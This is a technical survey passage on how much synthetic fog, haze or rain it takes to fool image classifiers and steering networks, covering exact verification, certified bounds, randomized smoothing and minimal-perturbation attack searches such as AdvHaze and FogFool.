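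In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) later applied the method to fog. For a network with 88,010 parameters, they drew 100 lines, each from a clean handwritten digit to the same digit with simulated fog. Computing all the pieces took 1.0 second and gave 16,024 end points, about 160 per line. They did not report thresholds because their aim was to correct the network's weights, but the margins at those end points would give the thresholds immediately. Images partway along each line are blends of the clean and foggy images, which do not always match a thinner fog.

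As uniform haze of one colour thickens, the image follows a straight line, so ExactLine applies directly. Allowing any shade of grey adds a dimension. With w = εC, each hazy pixel is x − εx + w, which is linear in ε and w together, and the possible hazes fill a triangle. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that two-dimensional regions are practical for medium-sized networks. Fog with a depth map is harder because the image then follows a curve.

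### Bounds from below and above

For larger networks, computing the exact threshold may take too long, but it can still be bounded. Any density at which the network mislabels the picture is an upper bound, and a lower bound comes from a certificate, which is a proof that the network labels the picture correctly throughout a range of densities. If a certificate covers every density up to 0.15 and the network mislabels the picture at 0.60, the threshold lies between 0.15 and 0.60.

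Ordinary halving returns an interval whose upper end is a density that fools the network and whose lower end is only a density at which the network is right. The two ends are therefore not a pair of such bounds. In the sign example, the threshold lies outside the returned interval, which runs from 0.5996 to 0.6016.

CROWN is a fast way to compute lower bounds. It encloses each unit's response between two straight lines and combines these limits through the layers (*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, 2018). The resulting range always contains the output, though the true range may be narrower. CROWN also works for networks with smooth units, such as the sigmoid, to which ExactLine does not apply.

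A loose bound can make a proof fail even when the network is safe. If the margin in the example were 0.1 higher everywhere, its lowest value on densities from 0 to 0.3 would be 0.05, at 0.225, so no haze in that range would fool the network. However, the first unit switches on within the range, so a straight line that never exceeds the unit's output must lie below it at some densities. If that line is zero, the lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 2ε, which falls to −0.1 at a density of 0.3, and the proof fails.

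Cutting the range into four equal pieces solves the problem here. The unit is then either off or on throughout each piece, so the straight lines match its output exactly, and the lowest bound is 0.05. Such cuts take little computation when only the density varies, but they would take far more with thousands of free pixels, since cutting each of n ranges in half produces 2ⁿ boxes.

A verifier that expects a range of inputs can handle haze without changing its method. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) adds a layer before the network that applies the transformation, so the input becomes the transformation's settings instead of the pixels. Its examples include hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation, but not fog. For uniform haze, each hazy pixel is x + ε(C − x), so the layer would need only one input, ε,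 with a weight of C − x and a constant of x for each pixel.

Verification tools have improved a good deal since *DeepCert*. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN placed first. This descendant of CROWN splits a problem into smaller cases to tighten the bounds, handles convolutional networks and transformers, and runs on graphics processors.

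Ladner and colleagues also explain that proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round, so two programs can give different results for an input very close to a decision boundary. This affects every fooling threshold, because a minimal perturbation always lies that close. The competition now requires a fooling input to stay exactly within the permitted range. It doesn't penalise an input whose outputs miss the required condition by up to 0.0001, but such an input can't overturn another program's proof.

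For most thresholds, this uncertainty is negligible. In the sign example, the margin falls by 2 per unit of density as it crosses zero at 0.20, so an error of 0.0001 in the margin shifts the threshold by 0.00005. The uncertainty could matter if the margin barely dips below zero, for example to −0.00001 at a density of 0.2, and then stays positive up to 0.6. In that case, rounding would determine whether the threshold is 0.2 or 0.6.

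### Smoothing over random fog

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for networks of any size, but it replaces the original classifier with one that runs the network on many randomly altered copies of a picture and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture changes the mix of altered copies only slightly, so a label with a large enough majority remains the most common.

In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) extended this idea from random pixel noise to random transformations. The simplest case is what they call a resolvable transformation, where applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once with a different setting. Rotation isn't resolvable because each rotation requires interpolating between pixels, so rotating twice by 15° gives a slightly different picture from rotating once by 30°. They handle rotation by testing closely spaced angles and bounding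 the error between them.

| Method | Transformations certified |
|---|---|
| TSS | Gaussian blur, brightness, contrast, translation, rotation, scaling and some combinations |
| GSmooth | The same basic types, plus rotational, defocus and zoom blur, and pixelation |
| General Lipschitz | Gaussian blur, brightness, contrast, gamma correction, translation and combinations |

*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) handles transformations that have no convenient formula by training a second network to imitate them. It adds noise inside that network, derives a certificate for the imitation, and then reduces the certified range to allow for the imitation's errors. On CIFAR-10, it certified 45.3% of images for pixelation and 25.0% for defocus blur, within stated limits. The paper illustrates the idea with snow but reports no results for weather.

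*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certifies all the settings along a chosen curve. On ImageNet, it certified 69% of photographs for brightness shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction, about the same as TSS (68%) and GSmooth (67%).

Fog isn't listed in any of the three, but uniform haze fits the theory well. Adding haze of density ε₁ and then haze of the same colour with density ε₂ leaves a share (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) of the original picture, as a single thicker haze would. Uniform haze is therefore resolvable, and its optical depths add up.

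Grey haze is also a special case of a transformation that Li and colleagues certify, a change of brightness and contrast written as eᵏ(x + b). For haze, eᵏ = 1 − ε and b = εC/(1 − ε). Hao and colleagues report that TSS certified 82.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures for brightness and contrast settings up to 0.4. If these settings refer to k and b, the range includes white haze up to a density of about 0.28. The published certificates may therefore already cover thin haze, though nobody designed them for it.

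A certificate aimed at haze is easy to derive. Suppose the smoothed classifier adds random haze whose optical depth follows an exponential distribution with mean m, and the original network is wrong on a share q of these hazy copies. If the picture already contains haze of optical depth a, any given total depth becomes at most e^(a/m) times as likely as before. The share of wrong answers is then at most q × e^(a/m). The correct label keeps its majority as long as this stays below one half, which gives

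a < m × ln(1/(2q))

The network in the sign example fails at densities between 0.20 and 0.25 and above 0.60. If m is 0.5, random haze falls in the first range 7.75% of the time and in the second 16%, so q is 23.75%. The certificate then covers optical depths up to 0.37, or densities up to about 0.31. In practice, q would have to be estimated from random samples, so the certificate would hold only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

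The smoothed classifier is therefore provably correct at a density of 0.22, where the original network is wrong. Its certificate is a lower bound only on its own fooling threshold, not on the original network's. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each picture.

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, object that existing certificates of this kind cover only transformations fixed in advance. To avoid choosing a transformation, they find the 500 pictures in a dataset most similar to a given picture and add noise in the directions in which these differ. This may suit someone who wants robustness to natural variation in general, but it is less useful for fog than the earlier methods, because a certified region shaped by neighbouring pictures doesn't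 correspond to any range of fog densities.

### Steering between clear air and fog

Ghalan and colleagues used CROWN to check their steering networks at every blend strength s, from the clear render (s = 0) to the full condition (s = 1). They did this for fog, darkness and low sun.

They worked with two roads in the CARLA simulator, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and another in all four conditions. The networks are small, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units. They control only the steering, while the car stays at 20 miles per hour.

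A steering network has no labels, so the study needed another definition of failure. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m (2.19 feet) on each side. If the steering is wrong by a constant angle Δ for T seconds, the car drifts sideways by

drift = v²T²Δ / (2L)

where v is its speed and L the distance between its axles. The researchers set T to 1.85 seconds, which makes the largest acceptable error about 0.84°. They chose T by looking at when cars on the highway began to leave their lane, then used the same value on the arterial road.

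The criterion uses the steering error averaged over views along the whole route (133 on the arterial road), because an error in one picture matters little if the next picture reverses it. The error is the difference between the network's steering in the altered picture and in the clear one. Certifying a network requires proving that the average stays within the limit even if s takes a different value at every view.

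For each view, Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 pieces and computed a CROWN bound on each. The number of pieces mattered, since with only four, one bound was 1.07 times the limit. A more elaborate version of CROWN took much longer and barely improved the bounds.

They overstate the difficulty when they point out that ten strengths at each of 133 views make 10¹³³ combinations, too many to drive or sample. The largest possible average error is the average of the largest errors at each view, so testing ten strengths at each view finds the worst combination in 1,330 runs of the network. The proof adds coverage of the strengths between the ten.

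The researchers also drove each network around its road in each condition at full strength. The table gives the car's largest distance from the lane centre and the result of the proof. It omits clear conditions, where the difference is zero by definition.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained in clear conditions | 1.32 ft, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
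| Highway, trained in all four | 0.37 ft, certified | 0.85 ft, certified | 0.54 ft, certified |
| Arterial, trained in clear conditions | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, trained in all four | 1.95 ft, not certified | 1.00 ft, not certified | 2.19 ft, certified |

The car stayed in its lane in all five certified cases and in two of the seven uncertified ones. On the highway, certification matched the driving in every case, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had chosen T there. They do report that the verdicts hold over a fairly wide range of T. On the arterial road, certification matched the driving in four of six cases. One of those four was very close, as the car certified for low sun used up its entire 2.19 feet.

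For the two uncertified cases that drove safely, Ghalan and colleagues found separate strengths for each view that pushed the average to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night, so loose bounds were not the reason certification failed. But no single strength applied to the whole road exceeded the limit. The views are about 14 m apart, and real fog doesn't usually switch between thin and thick over that distance, so the certificate required safety under more variation than ordinary weather would produce.

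Even so, the arterial network's success in fog may have been partly luck. The researchers trained sixteen more networks for that road in all four conditions and judged their driving by a stricter standard. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it.

The most striking result concerns the arterial network trained only in clear conditions. At full strength, its average error was within the limit, at 0.69 of it in fog and 0.37 in low sun. The worst single strength lay in between:

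| Condition | Error at full strength | Worst strength | Error at worst strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 0.60 | 1.87 |

The network would have passed in both conditions if the proof had covered only full-strength images, because, as with the truck, it was fooled at a lower strength.

The car left its lane in full-strength fog, where the computed error was within the limit, so a larger error at a strength of 0.41 can't have been the cause. Ghalan and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that these intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane. The criterion evidently missed whatever went wrong, possibly because averaging over the whole route hid a large error at a single bend.

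The fog result is also very close to the limit. Because the limit depends on T², reducing T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would bring the error of 1.01 back within it. The low-sun result is much further from the limit. The strength of 0.41 gives the largest error, but it is not a fooling threshold, which would be the lowest strength with an unacceptable error. The researchers have not driven the car at either intermediate strength and leave that test to future work.

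## Searching fog patterns with many parameters

When only the fog's density can vary, a computer can test the whole range in small steps. This is impractical when the fog's pattern can vary, because there are too many possibilities. For example, if a 7-by-7 grid of control points sets the fog's thickness in each part of a picture, and each point can take ten values, there are 10⁴⁹ possible patterns. A search can test only a tiny fraction of them, so it needs a way to choose which.

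Several methods search for the smallest change that fools a network, but their inventors tested them on rotations, shifts and arbitrary pixel changes, not on fog. Most published fog attacks instead search for the most damaging fog of a roughly fixed strength.

### From the worst fog to the least fog

Attacks that search for the worst fog within a limit usually maximise a loss, most commonly −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label. This loss is 0.7 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%. It keeps rising after the predicted label has changed, so the search can continue past the decision boundary and tends to use as much fog as the limit allows.

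Repeating such an attack with smaller limits on mean fog density gives an upper bound on the lowest density that fools the network. Suppose the attack succeeds with a limit of 0.6, succeeds again at 0.3, fails at 0.15 and succeeds at 0.225. The lowest density is then at most 0.225. It could still be 0.15 or less, because the attack may have missed a fog that works.

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, measured how loose such a bound can be. They took an attack that Laidlaw and colleagues had designed to stay within an LPIPS limit, and searched for the lowest limit at which it still worked. On ImageNet photographs, this search typically gave an LPIPS distance of 0.058. A method built to minimise the distance found changes that fooled the network at 0.011, so the search had overestimated the minimum at least fivefold. In the ℓ2 norm, a stronger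 attack repeated with different limits found changes of 0.34, slightly smaller than the minimising method's 0.35, but it ran the network about six times as often.

### Moving along the surface of transformed images

ManiFool, the algorithm from *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, walks towards the decision boundary using only images that the transformation can produce. Each round has four steps:

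1. Compute the gradient of the margin between the correct label and one rival, which shows how to change the pixels to reduce that margin fastest.
2. Project this direction onto the surface of transformed images, which means keeping only the part that a small change in the settings can produce.
3. Change the settings by a small step in that direction and draw the new image with them, so that it lies exactly on the surface.
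4. Stop if the label has changed.

ManiFool repeats the walk for each of the most likely wrong labels and returns the shortest result. For uniform haze of a fixed colour, the surface is a line, so the algorithm would thicken the haze until the label changed. It would get stuck at the start if adding a little haze raised the margin, because the gradient would then point toward negative haze.

Manitest, the earlier method of Fawzi and Frossard, lays a grid over the settings and starts at the unchanged picture. It visits grid points in order of their path length from the start, tests the label at each one, and stops at the first that fools the classifier. Since it has already ruled out every closer grid point, this one is the minimum to within the grid spacing, provided the path lengths are accurate. They may be inaccurate when a step in one setting changes the picture much more than an equal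 step in another, but Fawzi and Frossard found them accurate in practice if the grid was fine enough.

The ManiFool paper tests both methods on 1,000 handwritten digits. Distances in the table are average path lengths divided by the size of the original picture.

| Transformations | Settings | ManiFool | Manitest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2 | 1.68 in 2.6 s | 1.54 in 2.7 s |
| Shifts and rotation | 3 | 1.40 in 3.6 s | 1.33 in 23.9 s |
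| Shifts and scaling | 3 | 1.41 in 6.2 s | 1.32 in 34.6 s |
| Shifts, rotation and scaling | 4 | 1.26 in 3.1 s | 1.25 in 29.5 s |

ManiFool overestimated the distance by 1% to 9%, a small loss of accuracy given its speed. The minimum distance also falls as the number of settings grows, as it must when the larger family contains the smaller one. Manitest's computing time grows exponentially with the number of settings, so it could handle haze with variable density and shade of grey but not a fog map with 49 control points. For uniform haze, path length equals ℓ2 distance, so a program could skip the route planning and test the hazes on the grid in order of that distance.

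### Adjusting the price of a correct label

Another approach turns the least-fog problem into a single sum to minimise:

size of the change + weight × margin

If the weight is too low, the search returns a small change that doesn't fool the network, and if it is too high, the change is larger than necessary. The best weight can differ by orders of magnitude between pictures and networks, so older attacks ran the whole search several times with different weights.

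An augmented Lagrangian method adjusts the weight as it goes. It raises the weight while the network is still right and lowers it once the network is wrong. A small example shows how this leads to the minimum. Suppose fog has density a over the left half of a picture and b over the right half, and the network relies mostly on the right half:

margin = 1 − a − 3b

Let the size be (a² + b²)/2, which ranks fogs in the same order as Euclidean length. For a given weight, the sum is smallest when a equals the weight and b is three times the weight. After each round, the search adds 0.05 times the margin to the weight.

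| Round | Weight | Left density | Right density | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0875 | 0.0875 | 0.2625 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The search finds the smallest fog that reaches the boundary, with a length of 0.316. Uniform fog would need a density of 0.25 on both sides, for a length of 0.354. Here too, the result depends on how size is measured. If size meant mean density, the smallest fog would leave the left half clear and give the right half a density of 0.33.

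In a real network the margin isn't linear in the settings, and Rony and colleagues found the textbook method too slow for it. They update the image and the weight together at every step, and smooth the weight to prevent jumps. For one handwritten digit, the smoothing cut the final ℓ2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. They also divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that very large scores alone don't distort the search.

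The method works with any measure that has a gradient, including LPIPS and 1 − SSIM. On CIFAR10, the typical change that fooled an ordinary network had a 1 − SSIM of 0.00001 after 1,000 search steps and 0.00004 after 100, so the shorter search made the same network look four times as robust. For two networks trained to resist pixel attacks, the longer search gave 0.0002 and 0.00028. The pixels could change freely in all these tests, so the results are weak evidence about fog. Even white haze with a density of 0.1 has a 1 − SSIM of about 0.02 on the patch used earlier to compare white and grey fog, which has an average brightness of 0.4.

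Even the best of these searches can miss smaller changes. On CIFAR10, Rony and colleagues' method found a typical LPIPS distance of 0.0060. An older method with restarts found a smaller one, 0.0047, but ran the network more than six times as often.

### Shrinking a large change with labels alone

The searches described so far are white-box. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, present the Boundary Attack, which needs only the final label. It starts with a change so large that the network is already wrong, such as random noise in place of the picture, and shrinks it as follows:

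1. Move a random short distance without getting closer to the original picture.
2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.

The attack adjusts the length of its random moves so that about half of them leave the image misclassified. Near a flat boundary, half of all random directions point to each side, so this share indicates that the moves are short enough that the boundary is roughly flat at that scale.

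On three ImageNet networks, the attack's typical changes were 12% to 24% larger than those of DeepFool, which uses gradients. Brendel and colleagues also ran it on two commercial systems, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. Its drawback is that it needs many runs of the network. In one example, the root-mean-square change fell to 0.046 after 1,229 runs, to 0.0025 after 42,213 and to 0.0011 after 200,667. Stopping at 42,213 runs would have given an estimate of the minimum more than twice as large as the final one.

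Solid fog would be a natural starting point for this attack, since it makes the network mislabel every picture except those whose correct label the network also gives to a blank image. The walk could then vary the fog pattern at random and thin the fog whenever the label stayed wrong. A map with 49 settings would probably need far fewer runs than a picture with 150,000 free values. But a walk that starts from thick fog can stop too early. For the *DeepCert* truck that misled the halving search, a walk down the density scale would also stop at 0.365 and miss the true threshold of 0.0723. With more settings, the walk might get around the correctly labelled region, but it isn't guaranteed to.

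### An illustration with a smooth fog map

The following design is an illustration, not a published method. It uses an adjustable weight to search for the least patchy fog that makes a classifier mislabel a 224×224-pixel image.

Place a 7-by-7 grid of control points over the picture and give each point j an optical depth uⱼ between 0 and 1. The optical depth at pixel p is a smooth average of the values at nearby control points:

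τ(p) = Σⱼ wⱼ(p) uⱼ

The averaging weights wⱼ(p) are never negative and add up to 1 at every pixel. The scattering law then gives the foggy picture:

x′(p) = x(p)e^(−τ(p)) + A(1 − e^(−τ(p)))

Fix the airlight A at a realistic grey, such as 0.85, so that the search can't hide the scene behind fog that matches its average brightness. Define the fog's size as the mean density, which is the average of 1 − e^(−τ(p)) over all pixels. The search runs as follows:

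1. Start with thin uniform fog by setting every uⱼ to 0.05 and the weight to 1.
2. Draw the fog, run the network and record the margin and the size.
3. Compute how a small change in each uⱼ would affect the margin and the size.
4. Change each uⱼ in the direction that reduces size + weight × margin, and return any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end.
5. Add a small multiple of the margin to the weight, but never let the weight fall below zero.
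6. Repeat several hundred times and keep the fooling pattern with the lowest mean density.

Limiting the optical depth to 1 leaves at least 37% of the contrast at every point. Without a limit, the search could hide a speed sign's numeral behind one opaque wisp while keeping the mean density low. Even with the limit, people would have to check the result.

Uniform fog is one of the patterns in the family, so it can be used to test the search. If uniform fog with this airlight fools the network at a density of 0.4, the smallest patchy fog has a mean density of at most 0.4, and a search that returns 0.45 has failed to find the minimum. Starting one run from that uniform fog guards against this failure, and starting others from random patterns shows how much the result depends on the starting point.

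### Two settings or a whole map

Gao and colleagues tested both versions of AdvHaze, one with two global settings and one with smooth maps. Each search started with an airlight of 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.1, then took ten steps of 0.01 in the direction that raised the loss, so neither setting could change by more than 0.1. The same limit applied at every pixel of the smooth maps, because blurring a map only averages neighbouring values.

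The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs on which each version fooled the network.

| Network | Two global settings | Smooth maps |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 2.9% | 99.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.4% | 99.5% |
| Inception-V3 | 8.2% | 96.4% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.1% | 99.95% |

On a second set of photographs, the global version fooled the same networks on between 6% and 17% of them, while the smooth maps fooled the networks on more than 99%. The airlight and coefficient had the same range in both versions, so the difference comes from the patterns.

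Gao and colleagues also tested each hazy picture on the networks that the search had not used. The results suggest that tuning the two global settings to a particular network achieved little. Haze tuned against MobileNet-V2 fooled it on 9.1% of pictures, but haze tuned against the other three networks still fooled it on 6.1% to 7.4%, so most of the effect must come from haze of about this thickness in general. Smooth maps were much more specific to the network they were tuned against. They fooled MobileNet-V2 on almost all pictures when the search used that network, but on 27% to 46% when it used one of the others.

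The attack's results don't show that its perturbations are minimal. Gao and colleagues limited the distance from a haze that was already present, not from the clear picture, so shrinking their limits to zero would still leave haze with a coefficient of 0.1. The attack also keeps raising the loss instead of searching for thinner haze. Starting from the clear picture would be a better way to search for a minimum, but the first step couldn't adjust the airlight. When the coefficient is zero, the airlight has no effect on the picture, so its gradient is zero.

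The low figures for two global settings suggest that, for more than 90% of the photographs, no uniform airlight and coefficient in this range would fool the network. Ten gradient steps can't establish that, but a grid of 20 values for each setting would cover the range fairly closely with 400 runs per photograph.

### Satellite pictures under tuned fog

FogFool fixes the amount of fog and adjusts only its pattern. Zhuang and colleagues trained eight networks on each of two collections of aerial and satellite pictures, UCM and NWPU. UCM has 2,100 pictures of 21 kinds of land use. NWPU has 30,800 pictures in 44 categories, not counting "cloud", which they left out because fog could make it a correct label.

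The attack takes 20 steps, each of which changes every value in the fog mask by 1/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and then blurs the mask lightly. It caused a wrong label on 96.8% of UCM pictures and 99.96% of NWPU pictures, averaged over the eight networks. When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong label, the averages were 97.7% and 99.93%.

In the UCM results, the attack on ResNet101 produced a chosen wrong label on 99.3% of pictures, but when it searched for any wrong label, it succeeded on only 96.3%. Any fog that produces the chosen label would also succeed in the second search, so that search must have missed fogs in its own family that would have worked. A low success rate for such an attack would therefore be weak evidence that a network is safe.

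Zhuang and colleagues write that they impose "no explicit perturbation budget", but the number of steps limits the tuning. Ignoring blurring, 20 steps can change a mask value by at most 20/255. The mask contributes 48% of the final picture, so tuning can move a pixel at most about 0.038 from its value in the untuned fog. Gao and colleagues allowed almost the same change, 0.039, in the conventional noise attacks they compared with AdvHaze.

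This calculation changes how to interpret the high success rates. Most networks kept more than 90% of their clear-weather accuracy under untuned fog of the same strength, which replaces 60% of each pixel's value. Adding a small tuned change to that fog fooled them on almost every picture. FogFool is therefore more like an ordinary pixel attack on a foggy picture than its name suggests. The last few steps can also leave quite fine detail, because each blur spreads a value over only a pixel or two.

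Tests with image filters give mixed evidence on this point. Zhuang and colleagues compressed the altered UCM pictures as medium-quality JPEG files, which removes fine detail. Against ResNet50, this cut FogFool's success rate from over 96% to 30.1%, compared with 28.1% and 21.6% for two conventional pixel attacks. Broad patches of fog should survive JPEG compression almost unchanged, so fine detail probably caused most of the errors. But when they used a filter that discards half the pixels and then smooths the picture, FogFool still succeeded on 68.3% of pictures against DenseNet121, while the pixel attacks fell to about 23%. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the fog's broad patterns. They may be right, but the filter may also make any foggy picture harder to classify. Testing it on untuned fog would show how much of the 68.3% comes from the tuning.

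Tuned fog also fooled networks that played no part in the search. Zhuang and colleagues tuned each pattern against three networks and tested it on the other five:

| Network | UCM: FogFool | UCM: best pixel attack | NWPU: FogFool | NWPU: best pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44.2% | 19.4% | 74.6% | 48.4% |
| VGG16 | 41.8% | 40.6% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| ResNet101 | 56.8% | 61.8% | 89.1% | 87.0% |
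| DenseNet201 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 91.3% | 87.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.6% | 68.9% | 87.5% | 84.6% |
| Average | 51.6% | 50.6% | 83.7% | 76.3% |

The "best pixel attack" is the one with the highest average. It beat FogFool for three of the five networks on UCM, and most of FogFool's lead in both collections comes from AlexNet. The comparison also favours FogFool because its pictures contain thick fog as well as a tuned pattern, while the pixel attacks start from clear pictures.

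Zhuang and colleagues kept the strength at 60% in every attack, so each success shows only that the minimum strength needed for that picture is at most 60%. Repeating the attack at 50%, 40% and so on would tighten this bound for each picture.

### A network trained to add misleading fog

The title of *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, the steering study by Machiraju and Balasubramanian, suggests a minimal perturbation, but the "minimum" in their method refers to the steering error. They wanted the fog to change the steering network's angle by at least θ, which they set to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees of the steering wheel. To do this, they added a term to the training loss of their fog-adding network:

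θ − |angle in fog − angle in clear air|

The realism terms had a weight of 0.8 and this one 0.2. With equal weights, the pictures became unusable.

As written, the term keeps rewarding larger errors past 0.5 radians, so a shift of 2 radians always gives a lower loss than a shift of 0.5. Because θ is a constant, it has no effect on how training changes the fog-adding network. Machiraju and Balasubramanian report that different values of θ led to different picture quality, but with this formula those differences must come from chance or from details of the code. Replacing the term with zero once the shift reached θ would remove the reward for going further.

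Their main result is an average shift in steering angle of about 1 radian. The average was 1.09 radians for a steering network called AutoPilot, about five times its typical error on clear test pictures, and 0.76 for a second network, Comma AI. These figures compare the angles for two foggy versions of each picture, one from a fog-adding network trained to mislead and one from a network trained only for realism, so they don't measure the shift from clear air to fog. The shift varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.9 for AutoPilot.

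This comparison helps separate the amount of fog from its pattern. Average SSIM to the clear picture was 0.52 with the misleading fog and 0.51 with the ordinary generated fog, and the root-mean-square change was about 0.22 for both. The fog that misled AutoPilot was no heavier by either measure, but it was different, since the SSIM between the two foggy versions was only 0.64. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another kind of image-translating network, however, the misleading fog for AutoPilot changed the picture more than the ordinary fog (an SSIM of 0.54 against 0.59).

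Ten people rated the fog's realism. On average, 48% of them found the misleading fog realistic enough when compared with photographs of real fog, and 43% preferred it to the ordinary generated fog. Machiraju and Balasubramanian conclude that it is comparable in quality to real fog, but ten people are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

An SSIM near 0.5 indicates a large change, similar to the one white haze with a density between 0.6 and 0.7 makes to the patch in the earlier table. The fog-adding network has no density setting to turn down, so the experiment provides no evidence that the perturbations are minimal.

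### Searches that treat the weather program as a black box

Some programs that add weather to images have no useful gradient. For example, if a rain program draws a whole number of drops, the image changes in jumps as that number changes. A search can still try different settings and use the network's outputs to choose what to try next.

Otte, Yang and Oswan (2024), in *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition*, used such a search on a network that marks railway tracks in photographs taken from trains. Their method, differential evolution, keeps a collection of candidate settings, each a sequence of six alterations from a list of twelve that includes fog, rain, snow, blur and noise. It creates new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third, and keeps those that cause larger errors.

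Otte and colleagues limited every alteration to a strength that on its own lowered the network's average score by about 1%, to avoid trivial results such as a blank picture. The score measures the overlap between the marked and true tracks on a scale from 0 to 1. Combinations of alterations lowered it far more, by between 0.08 and 0.65 across 30 groups of similar pictures. Blur appeared in the most damaging sequence for all 30 groups, but fog appeared in only three. The search took about 20 hours for a group of 300 pictures.

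These limits depend on the network, so a network that is more robust to fog would be tested on thicker fog. The method is therefore useful for finding a network's weak points but unsuitable for comparing networks. It also maximises the error within fixed limits, so it doesn't estimate the least fog that causes a failure.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to the least-fog problem in their study of rain, *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*. They attacked four CLIP-type models, which label a picture by measuring how well it matches a short description of each category. They used 300 photographs in 30 categories.

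The attack first blends a fixed layer of rain into the picture and adjusts only the strength of the blend. It then keeps that strength and adjusts the rain's brightness, density, direction and blur, the length and width of the drops, and several soft patches of light. For this second stage, the researchers used CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It works in rounds:

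1. Draw a batch of settings at random around a current best guess.
2. Draw the rain for each and score the results.
3. Move the guess towards the settings with the best scores.
4. Stretch the random spread in directions that led to improvements and narrow it in others.

A larger batch tests more settings in each round. Raising the batch size from 5 to 15 made the rain attack more successful, but raising it further helped little.

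The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. The models were between 93% and 98% accurate on the original photographs.

| Model | Full attack | Without the patches of light | Without drops of several sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 62 | 36 | 12 |
| Meta-CLIP | 56 | 45 | 17 |
| EVA-CLIP | 40 | 31 | 13 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 39 | 27 | 20 |

Part of the damage therefore comes from the artificial lighting rather than the rain. The first stage, which has only one adjustable parameter, fooled Meta-CLIP on at most 12.7% of pictures. As with haze, varying the pattern did far more damage than varying only the strength of a fixed pattern.

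The second stage minimises a sum that includes a term for the wrong label and several penalties for changing the picture:

max(0, δ − lead of the wrong label) + penalties

The penalties include 1 − SSIM and a distance between the internal features of a trained network, similar to LPIPS. Once the wrong label leads by δ, the first term is zero, and the search can improve its score only by reducing the penalties. Machiraju and Balasubramanian's loss lacks this behaviour, which pushes the search towards milder rain.

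The results still don't establish a minimum. The penalties have fixed weights, so different weights could give a different answer, and the strength of the blend can't fall during the second stage. Hu and colleagues also report how often the rain fooled the models but not how much it changed the pictures. They found that varying the penalty weights over a wide range had little effect on the success rate, so milder rain would probably have fooled the models on many of the same pictures.

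Hu and colleagues leave fog to future work. They could use CMA-ES to search the 49 settings of the smooth fog map without gradients, and replace the fixed penalty weights with a weight that adjusts to each picture. They would also need to report the size of the fog for every picture, since a success rate alone can't show how little fog was enough.

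## What minimal fog reveals about decision boundaries

The smallest amount of fog that fools a linear classifier can be calculated by hand. The calculation shows which features of the decision boundary this threshold depends on. Deep networks differ from this linear result in ways that researchers have partly measured.

### A flat boundary

Let g(x) = w·x + b be the score of the correct label minus the score of one rival, and let C stand for a whole picture in the solid fog colour. Uniform haze turns x into (1 − ε)x + εC, so the score difference becomes

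g(x′) = w·[(1 − ε)x + εC] + b = (1 − ε)g(x) + εg(C)

As the haze thickens, g moves in a straight line from its value for the clear picture to its value for the solid colour. It reaches zero at

ε = g(x) / (g(x) − g(C))

If g(x) = 2 and g(C) = −1, the threshold is 2/3, or about 0.67. If g(C) is positive, g never reaches zero, and no haze of that colour raises this rival's score above the correct label's. When there are several rivals, each has its own threshold, and the classifier first fails at the lowest one. Once a rival's score exceeds the correct label's, thicker haze only widens the gap, so a linear classifier continues to misclassify the image as the haze thickens.

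The distance to the boundary along the haze path can be much longer than the shortest distance. Suppose w has length 4 and the clear picture is 20 units from the solid colour in the ℓ2 norm. The haze path then meets the boundary after 0.67 × 20, or about 13.3 units. The nearest point of the boundary is g(x)/‖w‖ = 2/4 = 0.5 units away.

The haze path is about 27 times as long because it runs almost parallel to the boundary. Along the path, g falls by 3 over 20 units, or 0.15 per unit, compared with 4 per unit in the steepest direction. The threshold depends on w only through this rate of 0.15. Another classifier could have the same g(x) and g(C) but a w of length 40. Its haze threshold would still be 0.67, but its nearest boundary point would be only 0.05 units away.

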